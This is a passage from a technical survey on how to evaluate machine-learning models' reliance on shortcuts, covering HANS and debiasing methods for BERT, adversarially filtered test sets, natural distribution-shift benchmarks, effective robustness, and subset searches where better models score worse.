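A method's overall HANS score is a poor guide to its score on the weakest part of the test, even though HANS was built around that weakness. Bias product and learned-mixin +H are less than two points apart overall, but 40 points apart on their weakest parts. Reweighting has the best overall score, but bias product scores higher on its weakest part than reweighting does on its own. The weakest part also differs between methods. It is subsequence pairs without entailment for ERM and lexical-overlap pairs with entailment for bias product.

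Comparing the two halves also shows how much of a gain comes from answering "not entailed" more often. Reweighting raised accuracy by 34 points on the non-entailed half and lowered it by about 21 on the entailed half. On the lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 77.4% without entailment and fell from 96.3% to 67.9% with it, so the average stayed at 72.7%. All of the net gain came from pairs testing the other two heuristics.

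Random switching can't produce such a gain. Let $e$ and $n$ be a model's accuracies on the entailed and not-entailed halves. If the model changes a random fraction $t$ of its "entailed" answers to "not entailed", its HANS accuracy changes by

$$-\frac{t}{2}\,(e+n-1),$$

which is a loss whenever the model starts above 50%. But a model can gain by changing the answers it was least sure of, even if it has learned nothing new about the sentences.

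A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole improvement. If the model's confidence in "entailed" follows a normal distribution with the same spread on each half, and the model answers "entailed" above some cutoff, then $\Phi^{-1}(e)+\Phi^{-1}(n)$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, whatever the cutoff. This distance is about 1.5 for ordinary BERT and about 1.0 after reweighting. On these assumptions, ordinary BERT with a stricter cutoff would have scored about 77% on both halves, which is better than the reweighted model. The assumptions are crude, especially for accuracies near 100%, where $\Phi^{-1}$ magnifies small differences. Still, the published scores are no evidence that reweighting made BERT better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

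A stricter cutoff may still be useful. MNLI accuracy hardly changed, so the reweighted model can't be rejecting entailment everywhere. It has become more reluctant to infer entailment from overlap, as Clark's team intended. A researcher interested in the worst group would count that as progress, but one interested in whether BERT understands syntax would not. Researchers have to report accuracy on both halves of the test set, because a model that never answers "entailed" scores 100% on the half where the heuristics fail.

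### Training without a description of the shortcut

Clark and colleagues had to know about word overlap to build their simple classifier. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, replaced that classifier with a weak model that learns easy patterns by itself.

The idea rests on an experiment that added a digit, as an artificial shortcut, to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. Depending on the version, the digit matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these pairs and was misleading in the rest. Early in training, BERT got every test pair right when the digit was correct and almost none right when it was wrong. By the end of training, its accuracy with misleading digits had partly recovered, to 78.5% in the 60% version but only 61.7% in the 90% version. On ordinary pairs without digits, the two models scored 84.1% and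 83.6%, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them.

The method makes use of this early reliance on surface patterns. For MNLI, a copy of BERT trains on a random sample of 2,000 pairs, going through them three times, and then predicts labels for the rest of the training set. If it gives the correct label a high probability $p_b$, a surface pattern probably suffices for that pair. The main model then trains on the loss

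$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-p_b)\,\log p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the main model's own probability for the correct label. A pair that the weak model gets right with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05, and a pair that it gets wrong with the same confidence has a weight of at least 0.95.

The weak model must be overconfident for these weights to separate the pairs. After a single pass through 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a confidence of only about 0.4, slightly above chance for three labels. The researchers therefore chose a sample size and number of passes that gave 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training pairs, with more than 90% of predictions above 0.9 in confidence. They needed no challenge set to make this choice and, unlike in JTT, a similar method from the following year, no group labels.

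Reweighting makes the model learn less from the easy pairs, which also contain useful information. A remedy called annealing gradually flattens the weak model's probabilities during training so that the easy pairs regain some weight.

They also tested the method on two tasks besides NLI. In fact verification, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. In the FEVER training data, phrases such as "did not" in the claim are associated with the label "refutes", and the FEVER-Symmetric test set is designed to make such cues less useful. In paraphrase identification, a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Many models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) rely on shared words, and PAWS contains pairs that share many words but may or may not be paraphrases. Scores on these last two sets are F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's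 predictions of a given class that are correct) with recall (the share of that class's examples that it finds).

| Test data | BERT with ERM | Reweighting, shortcut specified | Reweighting, shortcut not specified | Same, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| HANS | 61.5 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1 | 66.5 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
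| QQP, duplicates | 87.9 | 85.5 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.9 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 48.7 | 49.7 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.6 | 51.2 | 69.9 | 61.8 |

On HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, the method does about as well as reweighting with a known shortcut. The gain on PAWS non-duplicates is far larger, at 52 points without annealing, but the model does worse on duplicates in both PAWS and the original data. So some of the gain must come from predicting "not a duplicate" more often.

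Results on HANS show a milder version of the same trade-off. With annealing, accuracy on pairs without entailment rose from 51.8% to 77.1% for lexical overlap, from 7.4% to 30.5% for subsequences, and from 14.5% to 37.4% for constituents. On pairs with entailment, it fell by 11.3, 3.5 and 4.1 points, in the same order. The distance measure from the previous calculation stays at about 1.4, so a stricter cutoff for predicting entailment could again explain most of the gain. Even with annealing, the model gets more than two thirds of the subsequence pairs without entailment wrong.

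### A shortcut hidden only from the method

Utama and colleagues accurately describe their experiments as a simulation of not knowing the shortcut. The experiment shows that their method can reduce one particular weakness, reliance on word overlap, without being given a description of it. But HANS exists because McCoy's team had already thought of that shortcut. Concluding that the method would also help with a weakness nobody has thought of requires assuming that unnoticed shortcuts resemble the noticed ones.

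There is some reason to believe this, because the same procedure worked on three tasks and nobody tuned it on the challenge sets. A gain from a method designed around word overlap would be weaker evidence, since such a method would be unlikely to help with anything else.

The known shortcuts are a biased sample. People found them because they are simple enough to notice and describe, and simple patterns are also the ones that a weak model learns from 2,000 examples. Both the researchers and the weak model could miss a stylistic cue that BERT needs most of its training to learn, and HANS would not reveal it. The check on the weak model also covered only shortcuts that researchers could already describe. The researchers trained ten of these models and tested them on MNLI pairs that were easy or hard to solve by word overlap. Accuracy was 79% to 85% on the easy pairs and 56% to 59% on the hard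 ones. When the pairs were split by cues in the hypothesis instead, accuracy was 72% to 77% on the easy pairs and 48% to 50% on the hard ones. (One of the ten models learned nothing and guessed at random.) These results confirm that the weak model finds those two shortcuts.

They also tested models trained on MNLI on four other NLI datasets, using a method that lowers the model's confidence on easy pairs instead of giving those pairs less weight. When the method targeted word overlap, accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two datasets and fell by about half a point on the other two. When no target was specified, accuracy rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average. This suggests broader robustness, but the improvements are small, and nobody knows which shortcuts those datasets make less reliable.

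A model's HANS score can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a different group in another task. In experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS. But when they trained both models with ERM to detect toxic comments, RoBERTa had the lower worst-group accuracy across demographic identities, at 55.7% against 59.0%. RoBERTa's extra pretraining seems to have reduced its reliance on word overlap but not on the link between identities and toxicity. The task and training data also changed, so this doesn't directly test what HANS can predict within NLI, but it is evidence against treating robustness as a general trait that a model has or lacks.

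### Several test sets at once

Using more test sets covers more suspected shortcuts. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, did this to evaluate Q-Diversity, a training method that needs no group labels. A second network sorts the training examples into a majority and a minority, while the classifier reduces its loss on whichever group it currently does worse on. The method also blends pairs of examples to make the minority more varied. On the negation groups in MNLI, Q-Diversity reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 60.4% for ERM, when neither method used group labels for training or tuning.

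Seven other NLI test sets were used to compare average accuracy where shortcuts had no labelled groups. Q-Diversity beat ERM by 4.5 points on average across these sets, but the gains were uneven. The largest, 10.7 points, was on a set of MNLI pairs that tests whether a model guesses from the hypothesis alone. Negation words are one cue that allows such guessing, so this gain may reflect the same shortcut as the labelled groups. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on a collection of stress tests and fell by 0.4 on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task. On HANS it rose by 3.7 points, from 62.1% to 65.8%, but this score combines pairs with and without entailment, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on those without.

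JTT, an older method, had worst-group accuracy on the negation groups four to five points above ERM's, whether or not the methods had group labels for tuning, but its average accuracy on the seven test sets was 0.1 points below ERM's. A researcher with only those averages would have had no reason to prefer JTT. EIIL, another older method that infers groups, was 1.9 points ahead of ERM on the same sets, although Wu and colleagues write that both older methods did worse than ERM. Both did do worse in their sentiment experiments, where EIIL was 18.5 points behind ERM and JTT was 12.7 behind, while Q-Diversity was 0.9 ahead.

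Like an average over groups, an average over test sets can hide a loss on one set. The average also depends on which sets the researchers include. Adding a second test of hypothesis-only guessing to the seven sets would probably have made Q-Diversity look better without covering any new shortcut.

Baseline scores also vary between experiments. BERT trained on MNLI with ERM scores 62.4%, 61.5% and 52.4% on HANS in three of the works discussed here, and this 10-point range is larger than the gain from most of these methods. A comparison is therefore useful only if the baseline comes from the same experiment and from several training runs.

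### Test sets filtered against a model

Some constructed test sets start from a model's mistakes, so their builders don't have to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. In adversarial filtering, researchers run a model on a pool of candidate examples and discard those it gets right. ImageNet-A applies this method to real photographs of objects from the categories in ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled images. It keeps only the photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) uses people to find the mistakes. Writers saw a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a model would label wrongly. Other people checked whether the target label was correct. The writers tried to cause errors in BERT in the first round, and in versions of RoBERTa in the second and third.

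Filtering can find a weak group that nobody has named. Suppose someone used the ERM model from the Waterbirds table to filter pictures with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set. Birds on the unusual background make up 5% of these pictures but would make up about half of those left after filtering, even though the filter uses no background labels. The other half would be birds on their usual background that the model got wrong for some other reason. A gain on the filtered set could come from either half.

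The drawback is that the score depends on which model did the filtering. If $A$ is that model and $B$ is the one under test, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{filtered}}(B) = 1-\frac{P(A \text{ and } B \text{ both wrong})}{P(A \text{ wrong})}.$$

The score is the share of $A$'s mistakes that $B$ avoids, and $B$'s other mistakes don't count. Suppose $A$, $B$ and a third model $C$ each get 20% of the candidates wrong. If $B$ shares three quarters of $A$'s mistakes and $C$ shares two fifths, $B$ scores 25% on the filtered set and $C$ scores 60%. $B$ and $C$ are equally accurate on the full pool, so $C$ scores higher only because its mistakes overlap less with $A$'s. Even a second copy of $A$ trained from a different random initialization would score above zero.

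*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that, among 18 pretrained language models, filtering hurt those built on the same pretrained model as the filter far more than the others. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, especially when the filter was strong. Data that people had written to fool a model also showed signs of the same bias.

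ANLI scores from the experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava fit this account. They trained both BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with a method similar to bias product:

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| ANLI, round 1 (written against BERT) | 22.9% | 31.8% |
| ANLI, round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| ANLI, round 3 (written against RoBERTa) | 29.9% | 29.8% |

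RoBERTa is well ahead of BERT on HANS and in the round that used BERT as the opponent, but its lead disappears in the two rounds that used RoBERTa. The rounds also differ in their texts and writers, so the opponent may not be the only cause. A comparison of the two models on those two rounds alone would not show RoBERTa's advantage elsewhere.

Filtering also concentrates bad labels. The 2021 comparison found that filtering favors examples on which human annotators disagree. If 2% of the candidates have wrong labels and the filtering model's prediction differs from the label on 10% of them, wrong labels could make up as much as a fifth of the filtered set. A better model would then lose points for giving correct answers. The human checks in ANLI reduce this problem, though they can't settle ambiguous cases.

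A gain on a filtered set is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the tested models are to the filter. Q-Diversity raised accuracy on ANLI's third round from 28.9% to 32.1%. Random guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%, so the model may have improved by becoming less consistently wrong, without getting better at inference. A gain would be more convincing if it brought accuracy well above chance, held up under several filters, and exceeded the gain from retraining the original model with a new random seed.

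## Test sets collected under new conditions

Natural test sets avoid the bias of filtered ones because nobody selects the examples by whether a model gets them wrong. But a new source changes many things at once, and nobody records which changes affect a model's accuracy.

### What changes in each set

Several natural test sets use ImageNet's categories, so researchers can test an ImageNet model on them without retraining it. The last three test sets in the table come from *WILDS* and have their own training data. The sizes of ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

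| Test set | Contents | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10 images for each of 1,000 categories | A second team repeated the original collection process |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 1,000 categories | Color and most texture are missing |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions, 200 categories | Medium and style |
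| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs, 313 categories (113 shared with ImageNet) | Camera angle, pose and background |
| Camelyon17 | Patches of tissue, with or without tumor | Hospital, and with it staining and imaging |
| FMoW | Satellite images | Years (2002–2013 for training, 2016–2018 for testing) |
| iWildCam | Photographs from automatic wildlife cameras | Camera location |

Of these test sets, ImageNet-V2 differs least from the original ImageNet test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people classify its images about as accurately as the original ones, but models consistently do worse on them.

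ObjectNet comes closest to Waterbirds because it shows objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, but it also changes their pose and the camera angle. The wildlife camera images also change in several ways at once. A network could learn the vegetation at one location as a cue for the species that often pass there. Images from a camera elsewhere break that link, but they also differ in lighting and view.

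Unusually, researchers score models on FMoW by accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. This is worst-group accuracy for groups defined in advance, and those regions may not be where a model's shortcuts fail.

### Estimating the kind of shift

The definitions of correlation shift and diversity shift refer to features that nobody can observe directly, so in *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues estimated both shifts by training a network to tell whether an image came from the training or test data. The network reduces each image to eight numbers and also receives the label, so it can detect a change in the relationship between a feature and the label.

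The method then estimates how common each combination of the eight numbers is in the two datasets. Combinations that almost never occur in one of the datasets count toward diversity shift. For the other combinations, the method compares how often each label occurs with them in training and in testing, and adds up the differences to get correlation shift.

As a check, the researchers varied the link between color and digit in Colored MNIST. Color matched the class in 10% of the training images and in 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the test images. The definition gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0. They are a little low but in the right order. Estimates for less artificial datasets are harder to interpret:

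| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (hair color, with gender as the shortcut) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The Camelyon17 estimate exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a very large margin of error. The ImageNet rows are weak evidence about what changed. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, toys and embroidery, yet its diversity shift is near zero, while PACS, which also varies the style of images, scores 0.81. The correlation shift of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2 is close to the 0.55 that Ye and colleagues found for the standard Colored MNIST, where the shortcut reverses. Part of the 0.49 may be noise, because ImageNet-V2 has only ten images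 per category and the method adds up absolute differences, which are positive even when two noisy estimates have the same true value.

Ye and colleagues also compared ERM with 15 methods designed for shifted data, and none beat it on both diversity shift and correlation shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet did better than ERM on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and worse on three dominated by correlation shift. VREx and group DRO showed the opposite pattern.

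This makes sense given how some of the methods work. SagNet is designed to make a network insensitive to style, which doesn't help if the shortcut is a person's gender. VREx evens out the loss across training sources, which discourages a shortcut whose strength varies between sources but doesn't prepare a network for a style absent from all of them.

The margins are small, though. VREx and group DRO lead under correlation shift only because of their results on Colored MNIST, and a difference of 0.1 points on PACS was enough to count as a win.

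Ye and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet with four methods and tested them on ImageNet-V2. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. They take this to confirm that methods suited to diversity shift do badly under correlation shift. But CORAL, SagNet and RSC may have lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself, which would also have lowered their scores on ImageNet-V2.

### Thousands of models near one line

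That explanation is plausible because accuracy on ImageNet almost completely predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The broadest evidence for such patterns comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

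Both axes use the rescaling $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% into 0, 1 and 2. A rise from 84% to 97.7% therefore covers the same distance on the axis as a rise from 50% to 84%. Without the rescaling, the points form a less regular pattern because accuracy cannot go above 100%.

The table shows how well a straight line fits the rescaled accuracies. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories.

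| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

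Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy but left it on the same linear trend between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 accuracy.

This regularity is a problem for a researcher who wants a proxy for worst-group accuracy. If ordinary accuracy determines the shifted score, the shifted score adds almost no information. The three ERM runs on Waterbirds had similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies, and a proxy set on which every model lies close to the line would give models like these similar scores. This fits the argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that a valid benchmark should not show a strong positive linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

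Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, only reduced it. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added independently to each pixel, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

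A simple model shows how a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs of each class are spread evenly around a center $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and changes $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 then satisfies

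$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}}) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term on the right defines a line that all models share, and the second moves each model off that line. But a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$. With the 100,000 dimensions in Miller and colleagues' simulation, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.003, so the models stay very close to the line.

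This explanation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut points in the opposite direction to a feature that some models use. $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is then large and negative for those models but near zero for models that ignore the shortcut, so the models no longer fall on a single line. If this explanation is right, a tight line suggests that the shift did not affect any feature that distinguishes the models.

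### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues had already proposed a way to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They fitted a line to 78 standard ImageNet models, trained without any technique aimed at robustness, and measured how far other models lie above or below it. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

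$$\rho(f) \;=\; \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

For example, suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4 on the rescaled axes. Models C and D have the same accuracies as two hypothetical models that Taori and colleagues use to explain the idea.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
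|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 76% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| After retraining | 80% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Model C | 80% | 75% | 67% | +8 points |
| Model D | 90% | 76% | 81% | −5 points |

Retraining raises shifted accuracy by five points but leaves effective robustness at zero. The gain helps anyone who uses the model on such images, but it is not evidence that the model relies less on a shortcut, because a standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy would have scored the same. Model D scores one point higher than model C on the shifted data, but lower than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

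Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural test sets. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, whose effective robustness was between 1.1 and 2.1 points. But more data did not reliably help, since a network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

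A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy on the shifted test falls. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test that takes the worst prediction among neighboring video frames. For one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average, but ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the accuracy predicted from the line was even lower. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful technique to raise both effective robustness and shifted accuracy.

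The measure also needs a baseline that fits the data. ImageNet-A's images were filtered using ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on them, while accuracy climbs steeply among better models, so the researchers had to fit two lines instead of one.

Even with a good baseline, a model can earn effective robustness on the common groups and gain nothing on the rarest.

### Inverse patterns

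If accuracy on new data always rose with accuracy on familiar data, model selection would be easy, because the best model on familiar data would also be the best on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this is not safe to assume. They took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ERM models.

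Among models built on the same frozen network, longer training usually raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new one. Because accuracy on the familiar hospitals differed little between these models, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made the downward trend obvious. In some cases, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones and then fell, so the model that did best on the new hospital was not the one that did best on the familiar ones.

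An inverse relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, this time without the penalty. On Waterbirds, one of the four, stopping training when accuracy on familiar data peaked meant lower accuracy on the shifted data than stopping at another point.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because their models were too alike. Different architectures often learn similar features, and selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data discards those that would reveal the trade-off. To show this, they replotted only their ERM models trained for ten passes, pooling all ten starting networks. The falling trends were replaced by a vertical band, the pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset.

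The criticism applies less well to Miller and colleagues, who varied the length of training on CIFAR-10, FMoW and other data and still found a line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. They had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception. However, their study did not include models trained specifically to rely on different features. It shows what to expect among models that people ordinarily build but cannot rule out that unusual models would fall off the line on the same data.

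Teney and colleagues, by contrast, need only one clear case to refute the idea that higher accuracy on familiar data always helps, but their handful of datasets cannot show how common such cases are, as they acknowledge. Their most striking models are also last layers on frozen networks, deliberately trained to differ from one another. The two studies are compatible, because whether the accuracies fall on a line depends on the choice of models as well as on the data.

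### Test sets that the web already contains

All of this assumes that the test data are new to the model. A sketch is new to a model trained on ImageNet, but it may not be new to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each category. An open version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images.

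Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. To see how much similar images matter, they took a deduplicated version of LAION-400M and added ImageNet. They then removed every image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet image was, about 12 million of 201 million, and trained CLIP from scratch.

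Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R. It hardly changed on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. In a separate run that removed only the images too similar to ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP scored 44.8% on that set, while the trend line for ImageNet models predicts about 14%. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But removing the sketches closest to the test images leaves many other sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier, pruned collection were still renditions. This time they trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions and used it to build a training set of 57 million natural images. The table compares CLIP models trained on equally large sets.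 The natural column averages five test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the rendition column averages seven, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |

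Accuracy on renditions was only about half as high when the training set contained none. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, though all of these are far smaller than those used to train current models.

The second row matters most for proxy test sets. Adding renditions raised accuracy by more than 18 points on rendition sets and by 0.4 points on natural sets. A researcher who used ImageNet-R as a general test of robustness would have seen a large improvement, even though the model had mostly learned to recognize drawings. If the worst group consisted of photographs with a misleading background, the score would not have helped the researcher discover that.

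It is harder to tell whether ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are still out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. CLIP kept its effective robustness on natural test sets when trained only on natural images, but the web has photographs of objects from many angles and against many backgrounds. Nobody has a classifier that could find and remove every image resembling those in ObjectNet, because an unusual pose is much harder to define than a drawing.

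One response is to make images that the web doesn't contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression in ImageNet-C, an older test set of corrupted images, are all common online. They instead built six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from many smaller pictures. Accuracy varied far more between models on these images than on older test sets, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. The distortions are novel, but they mostly produce diversity shift. They test whether a model can recognize a bird through heavy clutter, and a model could pass while still associating waterbirds with water.

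Scores on the ImageNet variants have risen a great deal. The first row of the table gives the original CLIP's scores, from the 2023 pruning study. The other rows come from *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and are for relatively small models that, like CLIP, had no separate training on ImageNet categories.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
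| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 63.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% | 31.4% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP2 (B/16) | 78.2% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| PE-core (B/16) | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% | 88.7% |
| MoE-ViE (B/16) | 79.3% | 72.5% | 74.4% | 68.0% | 89.9% |

Accuracy drops by about seven points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 in every row, so web-trained models still lose about as much accuracy under the mildest shift as they did in 2021. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which has 200 categories, is close to its ceiling. The pruning experiments suggest that renditions in the training data account for much of this high accuracy, but outsiders cannot check this for MoE-ViE because 1.5 billion of its 3.5 billion training pairs are proprietary.

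## Subsets of natural test sets where better models do worse

A model's score on a natural test set is an average, so it can rise even while the model gets more wrong on part of the set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues studied test sets that show accuracy on the line. Their method, OODSelect, searches each set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It uses the correct labels but no group labels, so researchers can run it without first identifying a misleading cue.

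### How the search works

The researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, varying the architecture, starting weights and training settings. They measure each model's in-distribution accuracy and record which shifted examples it gets right. A toy version has four models and eight images, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | All eight images | Images 7 and 8 |
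|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 100% |
| F | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| G | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 50% |
| H | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

Over all eight images, shifted accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 1. On images 7 and 8 alone, the correlation is −0.94.

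Let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ is in the subset and 0 if not. For a chosen subset size $S$, the aim is

$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j} s_j = S,$$

where $d$ is the number of shifted examples and both accuracies have the standard rescaling. With thousands of examples there are far too many subsets to try. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, and minimize

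$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term penalizes a total weight that differs from $S$. Because the weights can now change gradually, a computer can optimize them in small steps, as in training a network, until most are close to 0 or 1.

This isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, and the results are sometimes erratic. On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.90 for a subset of 20 images, +0.40 for 50 and −0.58 for 100.

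### Where the line reverses

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inversion. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset that met this threshold. In the X-ray task, models trained on four public collections decide whether an image from a fifth shows any abnormality. The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models influence it less.

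| Shifted data | Models | Correlation, full set | Largest inverted subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
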